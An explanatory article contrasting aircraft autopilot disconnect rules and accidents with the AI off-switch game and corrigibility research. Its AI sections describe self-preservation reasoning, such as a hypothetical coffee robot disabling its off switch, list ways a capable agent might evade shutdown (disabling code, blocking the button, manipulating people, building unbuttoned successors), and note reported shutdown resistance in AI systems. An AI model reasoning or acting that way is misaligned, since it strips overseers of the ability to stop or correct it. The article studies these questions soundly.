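# Hard-Wired Autopilot Disconnects and the Off-Switch Game

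## Two answers to the problem of switching a machine off

Autopilot disconnects and the off-switch game both deal with how people keep the power to stop a machine that acts on its own, but in very different ways. An autopilot disconnect is a cockpit control, usually a red button on the control wheel or stick, that makes the autopilot release the controls no matter what it is computing. The off-switch game is a mathematical model from artificial intelligence research in which a robot chooses whether to disable its own off switch. The robot leaves the switch working because it may be wrong about what people want, and a person's decision to stop it is evidence that it is wrong.

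The autopilot disconnect button is an outside cutoff, which means it stops the system regardless of what the system computes or prefers. In the off-switch game, the robot shows deference when it lets the human decide even though it could have acted without her. Deference depends entirely on what the robot computes, so an engineer who relies on it, unlike one who trusts the button, has to get the machine's reasons right.

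### What an autopilot does

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold or reach targets the pilots have set. *Automated Flight Control*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the type common in light aircraft. This type controls pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and roll (how far the wings bank). It can hold a heading and an altitude, or follow a navigation system along a programmed course and down towards a runway. Airliners carry more elaborate versions with much the same job. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), a guidance document for makers of large aircraft, gives the main purpose as helping the crew with basic control and tactical guidance.

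An autopilot works in a loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's heading, height and attitude, a computer compares the measurements with the targets, and small motors called servos move the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The pilot can break this loop without any decision by the autopilot, using the disconnect, which AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes as a red cutoff switch on the yoke (the control wheel). Pressing and releasing this button is the most common way to disengage the autopilot, according to *Basic Autopilot Operation*, a manual from the cockpit electronics maker Garmin. Garmin's *Control Wheel Steering (CWS)* (2026) explains that holding the same button down temporarily disengages the pitch and roll servos from the control surfaces, so the pilot can fly by hand.

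The aircraft is still in the air after the autopilot disconnects, and the pilot is the fallback. The FAA requires a visual and an audible warning whenever the autopilot disengages, because a pilot must then take manual control immediately.

### Agents, objectives and expected utility

The argument for worrying about a machine's reasons, even if a button can switch it off, starts from a few terms that AI research shares with economics. An agent is a system that chooses among actions, and its objective is whatever it chooses them to bring about. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) used a similar definition in *AGI-08 Talk*, and added that he did not care what the goal was, or whether the builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or something else. An agent in this sense does not have to be conscious or fear death.

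A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how well it meets the objective. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so the standard way to weigh the possibilities is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the action. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest total.

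Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee, with a utility of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and it is otherwise certain to succeed, so its expected utility is 0.9 if it simply sets out. It could instead disable its switch before leaving. Nobody could then stop it, but the delay would create a 2 percent chance that the coffee machine will have closed. That plan has an expected utility of 0.98, so the robot disables the switch.

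The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a robot's preference for staying on can follow from the arithmetic, even when its objective doesn't mention survival or switches. The calculation treats the person who might press the switch like a flat battery, as an obstacle with a certain probability. Because the robot takes its objective as known, it doesn't treat her decision as evidence about what it should be doing, even though she might have a good reason for it.

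The result also depends on what the robot can do and represent. If its list of actions doesn't include disabling the switch, or its model of the world doesn't include the switch, the robot never compares 0.9 with 0.98.

### The shutdown problem

The coffee example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017), whose slides on the off-switch include the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro (2008) had made the same argument with a chess-playing robot, which he thought would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that if the goal is to play good chess, and a machine that is off plays no chess, then the machine should try to stay on. He wrote with some exasperation at the clever people who kept disputing the argument.

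A machine can have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody has programmed it with a wish to survive, as the coffee robot shows. Some of those who dispute the problem deny this. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a machine that is otherwise indifferent to whether it runs can still have a reason to keep running if stopping would prevent it from reaching its goal. This is a shutdown incentive, which is a reason, arising from the system's own objective, to make a shutdown more or less likely.

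That definition includes the word "more" because a machine can also have a reason to cause its own shutdown. Omohundro mentions a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but sets it aside as irrelevant to most real systems. A less unusual case arises when designers try to fix the original problem by giving the machine utility for shutting down. If the reward is too small, the machine still does better by staying on, and if it is too large, the machine does better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving until they do.

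In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) stated the problem in the form that most later writers start from. They asked for a utility function under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its ordinary task. Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. An inert machine, for example, never resists shutdown, but it also does no work. At the time, they knew of no solution that met all the requirements.

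An objective usually goes worse when its pursuer stops, but how often a real machine would have a shutdown incentive is a separate question. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many goals, and that respect for what people want could be among them. Staying on may serve one of these goals without serving the whole set. This seems right, and it means that the coffee argument establishes only a tendency in a certain kind of agent, not how every machine would behave. Thorstad also drops the rule against causing shutdown, since he sees nothing wrong with a machine encouraging people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

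The off-switch game uses uncertainty instead of payments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot the job of serving the human's utility but leave it unsure exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If the human understands her own interests and chooses well, she stops the plan only when it is bad for her, so the robot loses nothing by waiting and avoids harm it would otherwise have done. It therefore treats her reaching for the switch as information about its objective, whereas the coffee robot treated it as an obstacle.

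### What corrigibility means

A system is corrigible, roughly, if it puts up with correction or helps with it. The definition that Soares and colleagues give has four parts, and in plain words they are these:

1. The system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it tends to repair it, or at least tells the programmers.
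4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates new systems.

This definition requires a good deal more than stopping on command. A machine fails it if it stops whenever someone presses the button but talks people out of pressing it, or if it notices that the button is broken and keeps running without telling anyone. Nayebi (2026) still starts from a restatement of Soares and colleagues' requirements. Thorstad considers only something close to the first part.

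An autopilot fits the definition mostly because of what it cannot do. It tolerates the disconnect because no action available to it could prevent the disconnect from working. It does not manipulate the pilots because it has no model of what they think, and it creates no successors. If the button breaks, mechanics repair it. This agrees with Soares and colleagues, who say outright that simple agents are easy to stop with a button. On their account, trouble begins only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider ways around the button.

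"Corrigibility" rejects relying on restraint for agents that have an incentive to resist shutdown. In its comparison, nobody would fix a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The paper calls it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". It favors a machine that never has the incentive, partly because a machine more intelligent than its makers might get around a barrier that looked solid to them. Published a year before the off-switch game, the paper also doubts that uncertainty about the objective would be enough. The toaster comparison is a strong objection to adding a cutoff to a machine that resists, but it doesn't apply to the autopilot's button if the autopilot has no incentive for the button to compete with.

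### The claim that aviation settled this long ago

People have hoped to control machines through the power supply for about as long as they have had computers. In a 1951 radio address that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote, Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Aviation appears to have fulfilled this hope. The FAA has had guidance on approving autopilots since at least July 1968, the date of the circular that its *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) replaced. An older version of the US rule, which still appears in the FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (2022), required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively", so that it could not interfere with their control. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Flight guidance system* (2026), requires that each pilot have a quick disengagement control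 and that the autopilot not create a hazard when the crew overpowers it.

One can conclude from this record that a machine's motives do not matter, because aviation solved the problem of switching a machine off long ago with a physical switch. On this view, if the switch works regardless of the software, the theory of what an agent would prefer has little practical importance.

The conclusion is worth taking seriously, because a guarantee that holds whatever the software computes is better than one that depends on interpreting the software correctly, and nobody knows how to reliably determine a large neural network's objective from its parameters. But the conclusion treats three questions as one, and each needs different evidence.

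Autopilots have never resisted a pilot in decades of use, but unless they had some reason to resist, this is weak evidence that a switch would work on a machine that has one. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Dutch university project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of moves it searches, so more computing power would never lead it to defend its plug. That is a fair description of an ordinary chess program, and probably of an autopilot, whose outputs are servo movements. But the essay supports the blunt conclusion less than it seems to, because if it is right about such programs, the disconnect has never been tested against the problem that Omohundro and Russell describe. Omohundro limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems.

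If a machine had an incentive to avoid being switched off, a hard-wired cutoff would block only some of its options. Soares and colleagues list what a capable agent might consider: disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, manipulating people so that they do not press it, and constructing new agents that have no button. A cutoff that bypasses the software deals with the first of these. It deals with physical blocking only if the machine cannot reach the switch or the wiring. It does not prevent the machine from manipulating people, and it does not stop a copy running somewhere else. The possibility of resistance is no longer purely theoretical. Thorstad doubts that the available experiments support large conclusions, but grants that they lend some support to the claim that leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.

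An off switch is enough only if somebody notices that something is wrong, judges correctly that stopping is better than continuing, and presses the switch in time, and if the fallback then works. The off-switch game simplifies the fallback by giving a switched-off robot a value of zero, which amounts to assuming that stopping is always available as a neutral outcome. In flight, stopping is not neutral, because the outcome after the autopilot disengages depends on how well the pilot flies the aircraft from there.

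## What an autopilot disconnect does and what the rules require

In the United States, the requirements for stopping an airliner's autopilot are in federal aviation regulation 14 CFR 25.1329. Part 25 covers transport-category aeroplanes, including airliners and the larger business jets. About half of the section's fourteen clauses concern what happens when a pilot wants the autopilot to stop. Most of the engineering detail is in AC 25.1329-1C, a non-binding FAA circular that describes one acceptable way to comply. A manufacturer may propose another.

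### From the button to the warning

Clause (a) requires each pilot's quick disengagement control to be on the control wheel or its equivalent, such as a sidestick. A pilot must be able to work it with one hand on the wheel and the other on the thrust levers. According to the circular, a pilot should also be able to find the button without looking, and press it without changing grip or accidentally moving the wheel. Under the same guidance, designers should consider a pilot who is already holding the wheel far over or pulling hard, and who may need the other hand for the button.

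Clause (b) requires the manufacturer to assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage on command. The assessment falls under 25.1309, the general safety rule for aircraft systems, which requires more harmful failures to be less likely. The circular says the assessment should include an approach to landing. A manufacturer can argue that the crew could land safely with the autopilot still engaged, but should then demonstrate this in flight, through touchdown and rollout. The rule therefore allows a disconnect button that can fail, as long as the failure is rare enough or its effects are mild enough.

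If the assessment shows that the aircraft needs a second way to disengage, the designer should consider whether it is independent of the button, whether each pilot can readily reach it, and whether it could break without anyone noticing. The FAA has accepted turning the autopilot's engagement switch to "off", pressing a bar on the panel where pilots select autopilot modes, and using the trim switch on the wheel. (Trim is a slower adjustment, often of the whole horizontal tail, that lets an aircraft hold its pitch without steady force on the controls.)

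The circular does not accept circuit breakers, the small switches that cut electrical power to one circuit, as a means of disconnecting the autopilot. It gives no reason, but its conditions for a second means suggest one. A breaker may be hard to reach from one of the seats, and a pilot has to find it among rows of others that look the same. Pulling the breaker can still stop an autopilot, and a US Army aircraft manual, *TM 1-1510-218-10*, lists it among the ways to disengage.

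Clauses (d) and (e) limit the jolt when the autopilot disengages, which the rule calls a transient. In normal conditions the transient must be minor at most, meaning that it doesn't significantly reduce safety margins and the crew can handle it easily. In rare conditions such as large-drop icing, or after a failure, it may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. These limits matter because an autopilot can hide a problem by correcting for it. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, the autopilot holds them level with a steady sideways command, and the aircraft rolls when the autopilot disengages. The circular therefore recommends, under the heading "bark before bite", an alert while the autopilot is still engaged.

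Clause (j) requires the warning that follows any disengagement to be distinct from every other cockpit warning. The circular recommends that the sound continue until the crew silences it, for example by pressing the disconnect button again.

### Overriding without disconnecting

A pilot who sees another aircraft may pull on the controls without first pressing the disconnect button. The circular defines an override as an action the crew takes to prevent, oppose or alter what the system is doing without first disengaging it. Clause (l) requires that the autopilot not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force.

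This clause dates from 2006. The FAA explained its reasons in the 2004 proposal that led to it, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems*. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch quotes the proposal at length in its report on the Saab 2000, a twin-turboprop airliner (AAIB (2016)). Suppose a pilot pushes the control column forward while the autopilot is trying to climb. The push moves the elevator, the hinged rear part of the tail, towards nose down. The autopilot is still engaged, so it trims the rest of the tail towards nose up, and the two surfaces work against each other. If the pilot lets go, or the autopilot disconnects, the trim acts unopposed and the nose can rise violently. Accidents had already followed overrides, including the loss of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994. The FAA still chose not to prohibit overrides, because after some failures an override may be the crew's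 last way to regain control.

The circular gives designers two ways to satisfy the clause. The autopilot can disengage when the crew applies a "significant" force, meaning one consistent with an intention to overpower it, not a pilot bumping the column while climbing into the seat. On some aircraft types, 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) at the column or wheel counts as significant outside the approach. The FAA has accepted higher thresholds on some aircraft for approach, landing and go-around (an abandoned landing), to reduce nuisance disengagements. Below the threshold, the trim should not run against the pilot far enough to cause unacceptable motion later. Alternatively, the autopilot can stay engaged, provided that nothing hazardous happens during the override or when the pilot abruptly releases the controls.

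### How quickly the pilot has to act

A disconnect helps only if the pilot uses it before the aircraft is beyond recovery. Clause (g) prohibits hazardous deviations in the flight path even when the system malfunctions, on the assumption that the pilot begins to correct them "within a reasonable period of time". Chapter 9 of the circular gives numerical values for this period for use in flight tests.

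In one kind of test, engineers drive a control quickly to its full travel, a failure known as a hardover. The test allows time for a pilot without outside visual references to recognise that something is wrong, normally at least one second. In climb, cruise, descent or holding, the test pilot then waits another three seconds before responding. The wait is one second in manoeuvring flight and on approach, where pilots are expected to be watching closely. Under the circular, there is no wait after recognition in the final part of a landing, below about 80 feet. A cruising aircraft must therefore still be recoverable at least four seconds after the autopilot fails. The pilot may then overpower the autopilot or disengage it.

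Slow failures are harder to time. According to the circular, if the autopilot gradually rolls the aircraft in cruise, the crew may not notice for "a significant period of time" unless there is an alert for steep bank. The test times also don't guarantee how fast a tired or distracted crew will react, but they do show that certification depends on limiting the autopilot as well as providing a button. For instance, designers can restrict how far the autopilot may move the controls so that it can't do irreversible damage before a pilot can respond.

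### The helicopter rule

The equivalent rule for large helicopters, 14 CFR 29.1329 (eCFR, *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*), requires that one pilot be able to overpower the system enough to control the helicopter, and that each pilot have a means to disengage the system or any malfunctioning part of it.

The aeroplane rule requires a disconnect and requires that an override cause no potential hazard, but it has no clause saying that a pilot must be able to overpower the autopilot. An autopilot that could hold the controls immovably against a pilot would violate the helicopter rule outright. To show that it also violated the aeroplane rule, somebody would have to argue that the immovable controls were a potential hazard, which would be easy to do.

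Under an older formula, either the pilots had to be able to disengage the autopilot quickly and positively, or one pilot had to be able to overpower it. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, still gave this formula in *Automatic Pilot Servos, Servo-Disconnects and Overpower Forces* (2011), which reissued advice from 1972.

### What "hard-wired" can mean

Neither US rule contains the word "hard-wired" or requires any particular mechanism. People who call a disconnect hard-wired usually mean that it works whatever the autopilot's software is doing. Whether this is true depends on what connects the pilot's disconnect control to the servo.

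The most direct design removes the servo's power or uncouples its motor. Trio Avionics' *Pro Pilot User Manual* describes servos for light aircraft in which a solenoid (an electromagnet) pulls gears into place, and the controls move freely once the servo disengages. TruTrak Flight Systems' patent *Apparatus and method for servo control of an aircraft* describes an "engage clutch" that separates the motor from the output shaft. If the pilot's switch interrupts the current that holds such a coupling together, the disconnect doesn't depend on a computer processing the command.

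A slip clutch limits the torque the servo can pass to the controls, so a pilot who pushes hard enough makes it slip while the servo stays engaged. To test this on the ground in the Diamond DA42, a light twin-engined aircraft, mechanics following the maintenance manual *DA 42 NG AMM* (2018) engage the pitch servo with its drive speed set to zero and move the stick by hand through its full range, against some resistance. Dynon Avionics' *Did You Know Dynon Autopilot Safety* (2014) describes servos that a pilot can overpower even though they have no clutch, a part the company considers prone to failure. In either design, the autopilot keeps pushing back while the pilot overrides it.

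Airliners often use force sensing instead. A sensor measures the pilot's push or pull, and the autopilot disengages when it passes a threshold. The ATR 42 and 72, for example, have had force-detecting rods on the control column since 1993, with a threshold of 22 pounds. The AAIB compared what happens on a range of commercial aircraft when a pilot applies force or presses the pitch trim switches with the autopilot engaged. This is part of what it found:

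| Aircraft | Strong force on the controls | Pitch trim switches |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 family, A330, A340, A350, A380 | Autopilot disengages | Not used in normal flight |
| Boeing 777, 787 | Autopilot disengages | No effect |
| Boeing 737 Next Generation, built from 2015 | Autopilot disengages | Autopilot disengages |
| Boeing 737 Classic and earlier Next Generation | Autopilot changes mode | Autopilot disengages |
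| Boeing 747, 757, 767 with one autopilot engaged | Autopilot stays engaged but cannot trim against the pilot | Autopilot disengages |
| Fokker 70 and 100, after modification | Autopilot stays engaged and may trim against the pilot; an alert sounds | Autopilot disengages |
| Saab 2000 | Autopilot stays engaged and may trim against the pilot; a caution appears | No effect |

All these aircraft also have a disconnect button. On the older 737s, the autopilot switches to control wheel steering, a mode in which it follows the pilot's movements of the wheel. Boeing changed the design in 2015 because crews did not always recognise that the mode had changed.

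The survey describes behaviour but not circuits, so on some types where force disengages the autopilot, a simple electrical switch could trigger the disconnect instead of software. On fly-by-wire aircraft such as the A320 and the 777, though, electrical signals replace the mechanical link between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. A pilot's pull on the controls goes to the flight control computers, which stay active with the autopilot off, and can't make a clutch slip at the tail.

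Only a power cut and a slip clutch work regardless of what the software computes. Force sensing lets the pilot take over naturally and very quickly, but if software reads the sensor, the takeover also depends on that software working as intended. Designers have a reason to accept this, because a force threshold lets them choose how easily the pilot can override the autopilot. The Saab 2000's manufacturer defended its design partly on these grounds, telling the AAIB that letting the trim switches disengage the autopilot would cause more accidental disengagements, and that the system's main objective was "not to disconnect" but to assist a qualified crew.

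The FAA did not think the Saab 2000 would meet the current clause (l), because its trim could move fully against the pilot until the pilot's inputs had no effect. The European regulator, EASA, said it could not determine compliance without detailed analysis and tests. In its 2017 reply, which appears in the AAIB's *G-LGNO Safety Recommendation Document*, EASA thought simple improvements deserved further study but adding a force disconnect would be out of proportion.

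The red button may not disconnect the autopilot directly. On the BAe ATP, a twin-turboprop airliner, the button sends a signal to a controller. According to the AAIB (2022), the controller's analogue logic circuits then operate both the autopilot computers and the solenoids that engage the servos. After an incident in 2021, the company responsible for the autopilot's design worked out how this arrangement might fail. The metal contacts in a push button bounce briefly before they settle, which produces rapid pulses that a circuit normally filters out. If that circuit had deteriorated, the pulses could make the autopilot computer disengage while the solenoids kept the servos connected.

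The 2021 crew had reported something similar on an approach to the Isle of Man. The co-pilot pressed the button and heard no warning tone, and both pilots felt resistance in the controls, although their displays showed that the autopilot had disengaged. The commander then held down another button, which uncouples the servos while it is pressed, and landed normally. The AAIB found no definite cause. AeroInside's *West Sweden ATP at Isle of Man on Apr 9th 2021* relays that the proposed fault would leave a crew only three ways to free the controls: pressing that second button, overpowering the slip clutch or pulling the circuit breaker. But the fault does not fully explain the incident, because on this aircraft the commander's button should not have released the autopilot that the co-pilot was using.

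Electronics without software can also come between a disconnect button and a clutch, as in the ATP, whose controller is analogue. Mechanical parts can fail too. CASA warns that servos can deteriorate, often for lack of lubrication, until their safety mechanisms stop working, and that replacement servos that look alike can have very different overpower forces. A physical cutoff therefore still needs maintenance, even though it does not depend on what the software computes.

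### A button that did nothing

In *Along for the ride*, an article in AOPA's magazine, the pilot Jacobi describes a flight on which the normal disconnect failed. In 2006 he was flying a Pilatus PC-12, a single-engined turboprop, towards an airfield on the coast of Georgia. He levelled off at 1,500 feet and pressed the disconnect button, but nothing happened. His co-pilot's button did nothing either. He then lifted a safety cover and used the alternate trim switch, which should also have disconnected the autopilot, but that didn't work.

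Nearly a minute had passed, and the aircraft was crossing the airfield and heading out to sea at about four nautical miles a minute. When Jacobi pulled back, the autopilot pushed the yoke forward, and when he tried to turn left, it turned right. He threw the emergency handbook to his co-pilot, who looked up where the autopilot's circuit breaker was, confirmed it with him and pulled the breaker. The lights on the autopilot panel went out and the controls were free.

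This account is one pilot's recollection, written more than fifteen years later, and mechanics could not reproduce the fault on the ground. The PC-12 is also not a part 25 aircraft, so the event does not show that an aeroplane certified under 25.1329 failed to meet that rule. It does show that several controls may not be independent cutoffs. Both buttons and the alternate trim had no effect on the same flight, which suggests that they shared some part or that the fault lay beyond all of them, while the breaker worked because it removed the power.

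The FAA's circular does not count pulling the breaker as a means of disconnecting the autopilot, and the delay shows why. Jacobi had a second pilot to read the handbook and find the breaker. He points out that most of his readers fly light aircraft alone and could have to search for an unmarked breaker near an ankle while abandoning a landing in cloud. He carries red collars to mark the breakers in the aircraft he flies.

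### What makes a cutoff an outside one

A cutoff is independent if it works without relying on the system it stops. For example, a switch in the servo's power supply is independent, unlike a button that signals the autopilot to disengage. A second cutoff adds protection only to the extent that the same fault can't disable both, which is why the circular addresses independence first.

The cutoff also needs enough authority to override anything the system can do. On the ATP, a pilot can overpower the slip clutches with 44 pounds of force for the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and 50 pounds for the elevators. Most pilots can apply that much force for a while, but it would not be enough if the trim kept moving the other way. The cutoff therefore has to cover every route by which the autopilot affects the flight path, including the trim as well as the elevators.

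How quickly a pilot must be able to reach the switch depends on how fast the situation can get worse. The button under the thumb suits a failure that leaves a few seconds, while Jacobi's breaker was good enough only because he had clear air ahead and time to search. Quick reach is also the property most likely to conflict with independence, since a switch far enough upstream to cut everything may be a long way from the pilot's hand.

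A pilot taking over from an autopilot needs notice that it has disengaged. On a night approach to Guernsey in January 2016, the co-pilot of another ATP pressed the disconnect button repeatedly and heard no warning. The controls felt stiff, and both pilots believed that the autopilot was still flying. The AAIB (2016) reported that it had disengaged at about 220 feet above the airfield, according to recorded data. The crew abandoned the landing, struggled to control the aircraft's pitch, and realised only after levelling at 2,000 feet that the autopilot was off.

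Investigators could not tell whether the warning had sounded, because the cockpit audio was recorded over during later maintenance. The fault that the autopilot's designers proposed after the 2021 incident could also explain this one. If so, the recorder correctly showed the computer's state, but the servos were still holding the controls. Either way, the pilots were close to the ground in a strong crosswind and did not know whether they had control of the aircraft.

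## Accidents in which overriding the automation failed or misfired

In five accidents between 1994 and 2019, someone in the cockpit used the manual controls against the automation, which either kept controlling the aircraft or disengaged without anyone noticing. The autopilot disconnect button was not at fault in any of them. On one flight the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot too late, and on three others the dangerous commands came from a system that the button does not control.

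### A push that the autopilot trimmed against

On 26 April 1994, the co-pilot of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was flying an approach to Nagoya in Japan by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing. The lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when they grip the knob. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off at about 1,040 feet, above its descent path. The co-pilot pushed the control wheel forward to get back down. Thirteen seconds after he triggered the lever, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, possibly hoping they would help. Japan's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, does not establish which pilot did so. The aircraft was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots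 began commanding a climb.

The A300's autopilot trims the aircraft by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that carries the elevators. If a pilot pushed hard enough, an override mechanism disconnected the autopilot's actuator from the elevators and let him move them himself. It reconnected them when he let go. The mechanism had no effect on the stabiliser, which stayed under the autopilot's control throughout. The co-pilot therefore held the elevators nose-down while the autopilot drove the stabiliser nose-up. The Commission gives these angles:

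| Moment | Stabiliser, nose-up | Elevators, nose-down |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the co-pilot triggered the lever | 5.3° | 0–1° |
| Autopilots engage | 5.3° | 3.5° |
| Descending through about 880 feet | 12.3° (the limit) | 8.5° |
| Eight seconds after the autopilots disengage | 12.3° | 9.9° |

Moving the stabiliser one degree has far more effect than moving the elevator one degree. But for a while the two inputs roughly cancelled and the aircraft even descended, so it seemed to be doing more or less what the pilots wanted, although the control wheel was very heavy. The only signs that the stabiliser was moving were an indicator and a turning wheel on the pedestal between the seats, which were easy to miss in a dark cockpit.

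The co-pilot disengaged the autopilots 31 seconds after they engaged. The disconnect worked, but the stabiliser stayed at its limit, and two seconds later he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. An automatic protection against stalling then increased the thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over, still meaning to land, then abandoned the landing and applied full power. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and hit the ground less than a minute after the autopilots disengaged. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (1994), reported that seven of the 271 people on board survived.

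In most other phases of flight, the co-pilot's push would have disconnected the autopilot. After an A300-600 went badly out of trim in 1985, Airbus developed a function that disengages the autopilot when a pilot applies more than 15 kilograms of force (33 pounds) in pitch. The Nagoya aircraft was built with this function, but it did not work in go-around mode or in the last 400 feet of an automatic landing. Airbus may have made these exceptions to avoid accidental disconnects near the ground. The same push on the control wheel could therefore disconnect the autopilot or leave the pilot working against it, depending on the mode.

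Similar incidents followed at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, both after a change to go-around mode. In June 1993, Airbus offered operators a modification that extended the 15-kilogram disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet, but classed it as "Recommended", not "Mandatory". China Airlines decided the modification was not urgent and planned to make it when the autopilot computers next needed repair. None needed repair before the accident. The Commission concluded that the modification would have disengaged the autopilots and kept the aircraft from going out of trim. It blamed the delay partly on Airbus, which had not properly explained the earlier incidents to airlines, and partly on the French authorities, which had not made the modification compulsory.

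The crew may also have believed that overriding was safe. The captain had flown Boeing 747s, and the Commission thought he might have expected to override the A300's autopilot by hand, as he had on the 747. The A300's manual described the override as a protection against an autopilot behaving abnormally and prohibited pilots from using it when the autopilot was working normally, but it did not explain how to tell the difference.

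The hazard extended beyond Airbus aircraft. AINonline's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* describes a 1996 accident in which the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 pulled back against the autopilot and then disconnected it. The aircraft pitched violently, injuring four people in the cabin.

### A release that nobody noticed

A month before Nagoya, an accident on a closely related aircraft began with an override that worked as designed. Aeroflot flight 593, an Airbus A310, was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong on the night of 22 March 1994 (in universal time, which the official *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) uses). The captain had let his 16-year-old son sit in the left-hand seat with the autopilot engaged, and the boy asked if he could turn the control wheel. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A310-304 F-OGQS, Wednesday 23 March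 1994*, he turned it slightly, with a force of 8 to 10 kilograms, and held it there for a few seconds.

The force later rose to 12 or 13 kilograms, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. At that point a torque limiter disconnected the autopilot's servo from the ailerons, but the rest of the autopilot stayed engaged and kept holding altitude. With nothing controlling roll, the aircraft banked right at 2.5 degrees per second, so it took roughly 18 seconds to reach 45 degrees. Beyond that angle the autopilot could not maintain altitude, and the aircraft began to shake. The captain did not realise that something was wrong until the shaking began.

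The co-pilot had his seat fully back and needed another two or three seconds to reach the controls. The aircraft kept rolling to a 90-degree bank, pitched up sharply, stalled and spun. All 75 people on board died.

According to a note in the official report, quoted in MiGFlug's *Aeroflot 593*, the A310 had no light or sound to show that the aileron actuator had released, and the displays kept showing the mode the crew had selected earlier even after the autopilot disengaged. Popular retellings usually say instead that the crew missed a silent warning light. Later accounts disagree about whether to call the autopilot engaged or disconnected after the release. AeroInside's *Aeroflot A313 near Novosibirsk on Mar 23rd 1994* describes it as disconnected, but with its pitch channel still active. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the autopilot had released the ailerons but not the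 pitch controls.

The two accidents support opposite conclusions about how easily an autopilot should yield. At Nagoya, a disconnect at 15 kilograms would probably have saved the aircraft. Over Siberia, a release at 12 or 13 kilograms started the accident, and a stiffer autopilot would have been safer. But in both, force on the control wheel overrode the autopilot on one control surface and left it controlling another. Disconnecting the whole autopilot, with a loud warning, would have prevented the build-up of trim at Nagoya and given Aeroflot's pilots a reason to look at their instruments before the bank became steep. This suggests that making an override complete and obvious matters more than making it easy.

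### Commands that came from somewhere else

The captain of Qantas flight 72 was flying by hand when his Airbus A330 pitched down, so he had no autopilot to disconnect. On 7 October 2008 the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units, which supply other systems with values such as airspeed and altitude, began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected automatically two seconds later. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011), the crew engaged the second autopilot for 15 seconds and then disconnected it. About a minute and a half later the nose dropped.

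The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and fell 150 feet. It lost 690 feet in all before he could bring it back up. The drop threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling, and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Less than three minutes after the first upset, the nose dropped again, less steeply, and the sidestick again had no effect for at least two seconds.

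The commands came from the flight control computers, which stay active when the autopilot is off. These computers use the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, to keep the aircraft from stalling. They compared three independent measurements of it and normally averaged two of them. If one of those two suddenly differed from the other measurements, the computers used a remembered value instead for 1.2 seconds. This check worked for almost any fault, but the broken unit produced several spikes, and when two came 1.2 seconds apart, a false value could get past it. The computers then responded to the false value by commanding the nose down.

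Disconnecting the autopilot could not have helped. A similar button for the flight control computers would be hard to add, because the captain's own commands went through them. He seems to have regained control because the pitch-down command ended, not because his pull overcame it. The ATSB found that the command lasted less than two seconds.

The crew could switch individual units off, and the faulty air data unit worked normally after engineers turned its power off and on again. But a pilot has to know which unit is faulty before switching it off. The crew were receiving many warnings, most of them false, and before the first upset no message indicated a problem with the flight controls.

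The Qantas 72 failure was rare and doesn't show that fly-by-wire aircraft often overrule their pilots. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours of the A330 and its sister type, the A340, and considered the design flaw to be within the probability that the certification rules allowed.

### The switch in the 737's control column

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the dangerous commands came from software that works only when the autopilot is off. Earlier versions of the 737, unlike the A330, had an override that would have stopped those commands.

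An electric motor tilts the 737's stabiliser by turning a long screw. Pilots can run the motor with thumb switches on the control wheel, and automatic systems can run it too. If it runs when it shouldn't, a pilot on an earlier 737 can interrupt it by moving the control column the other way. Pulling back far enough triggers a cutout switch that stops nose-down trim, and pushing forward stops nose-up trim. The pilot doesn't have to work out which system has failed or remember a procedure, because any pilot pulls back when the nose drops.

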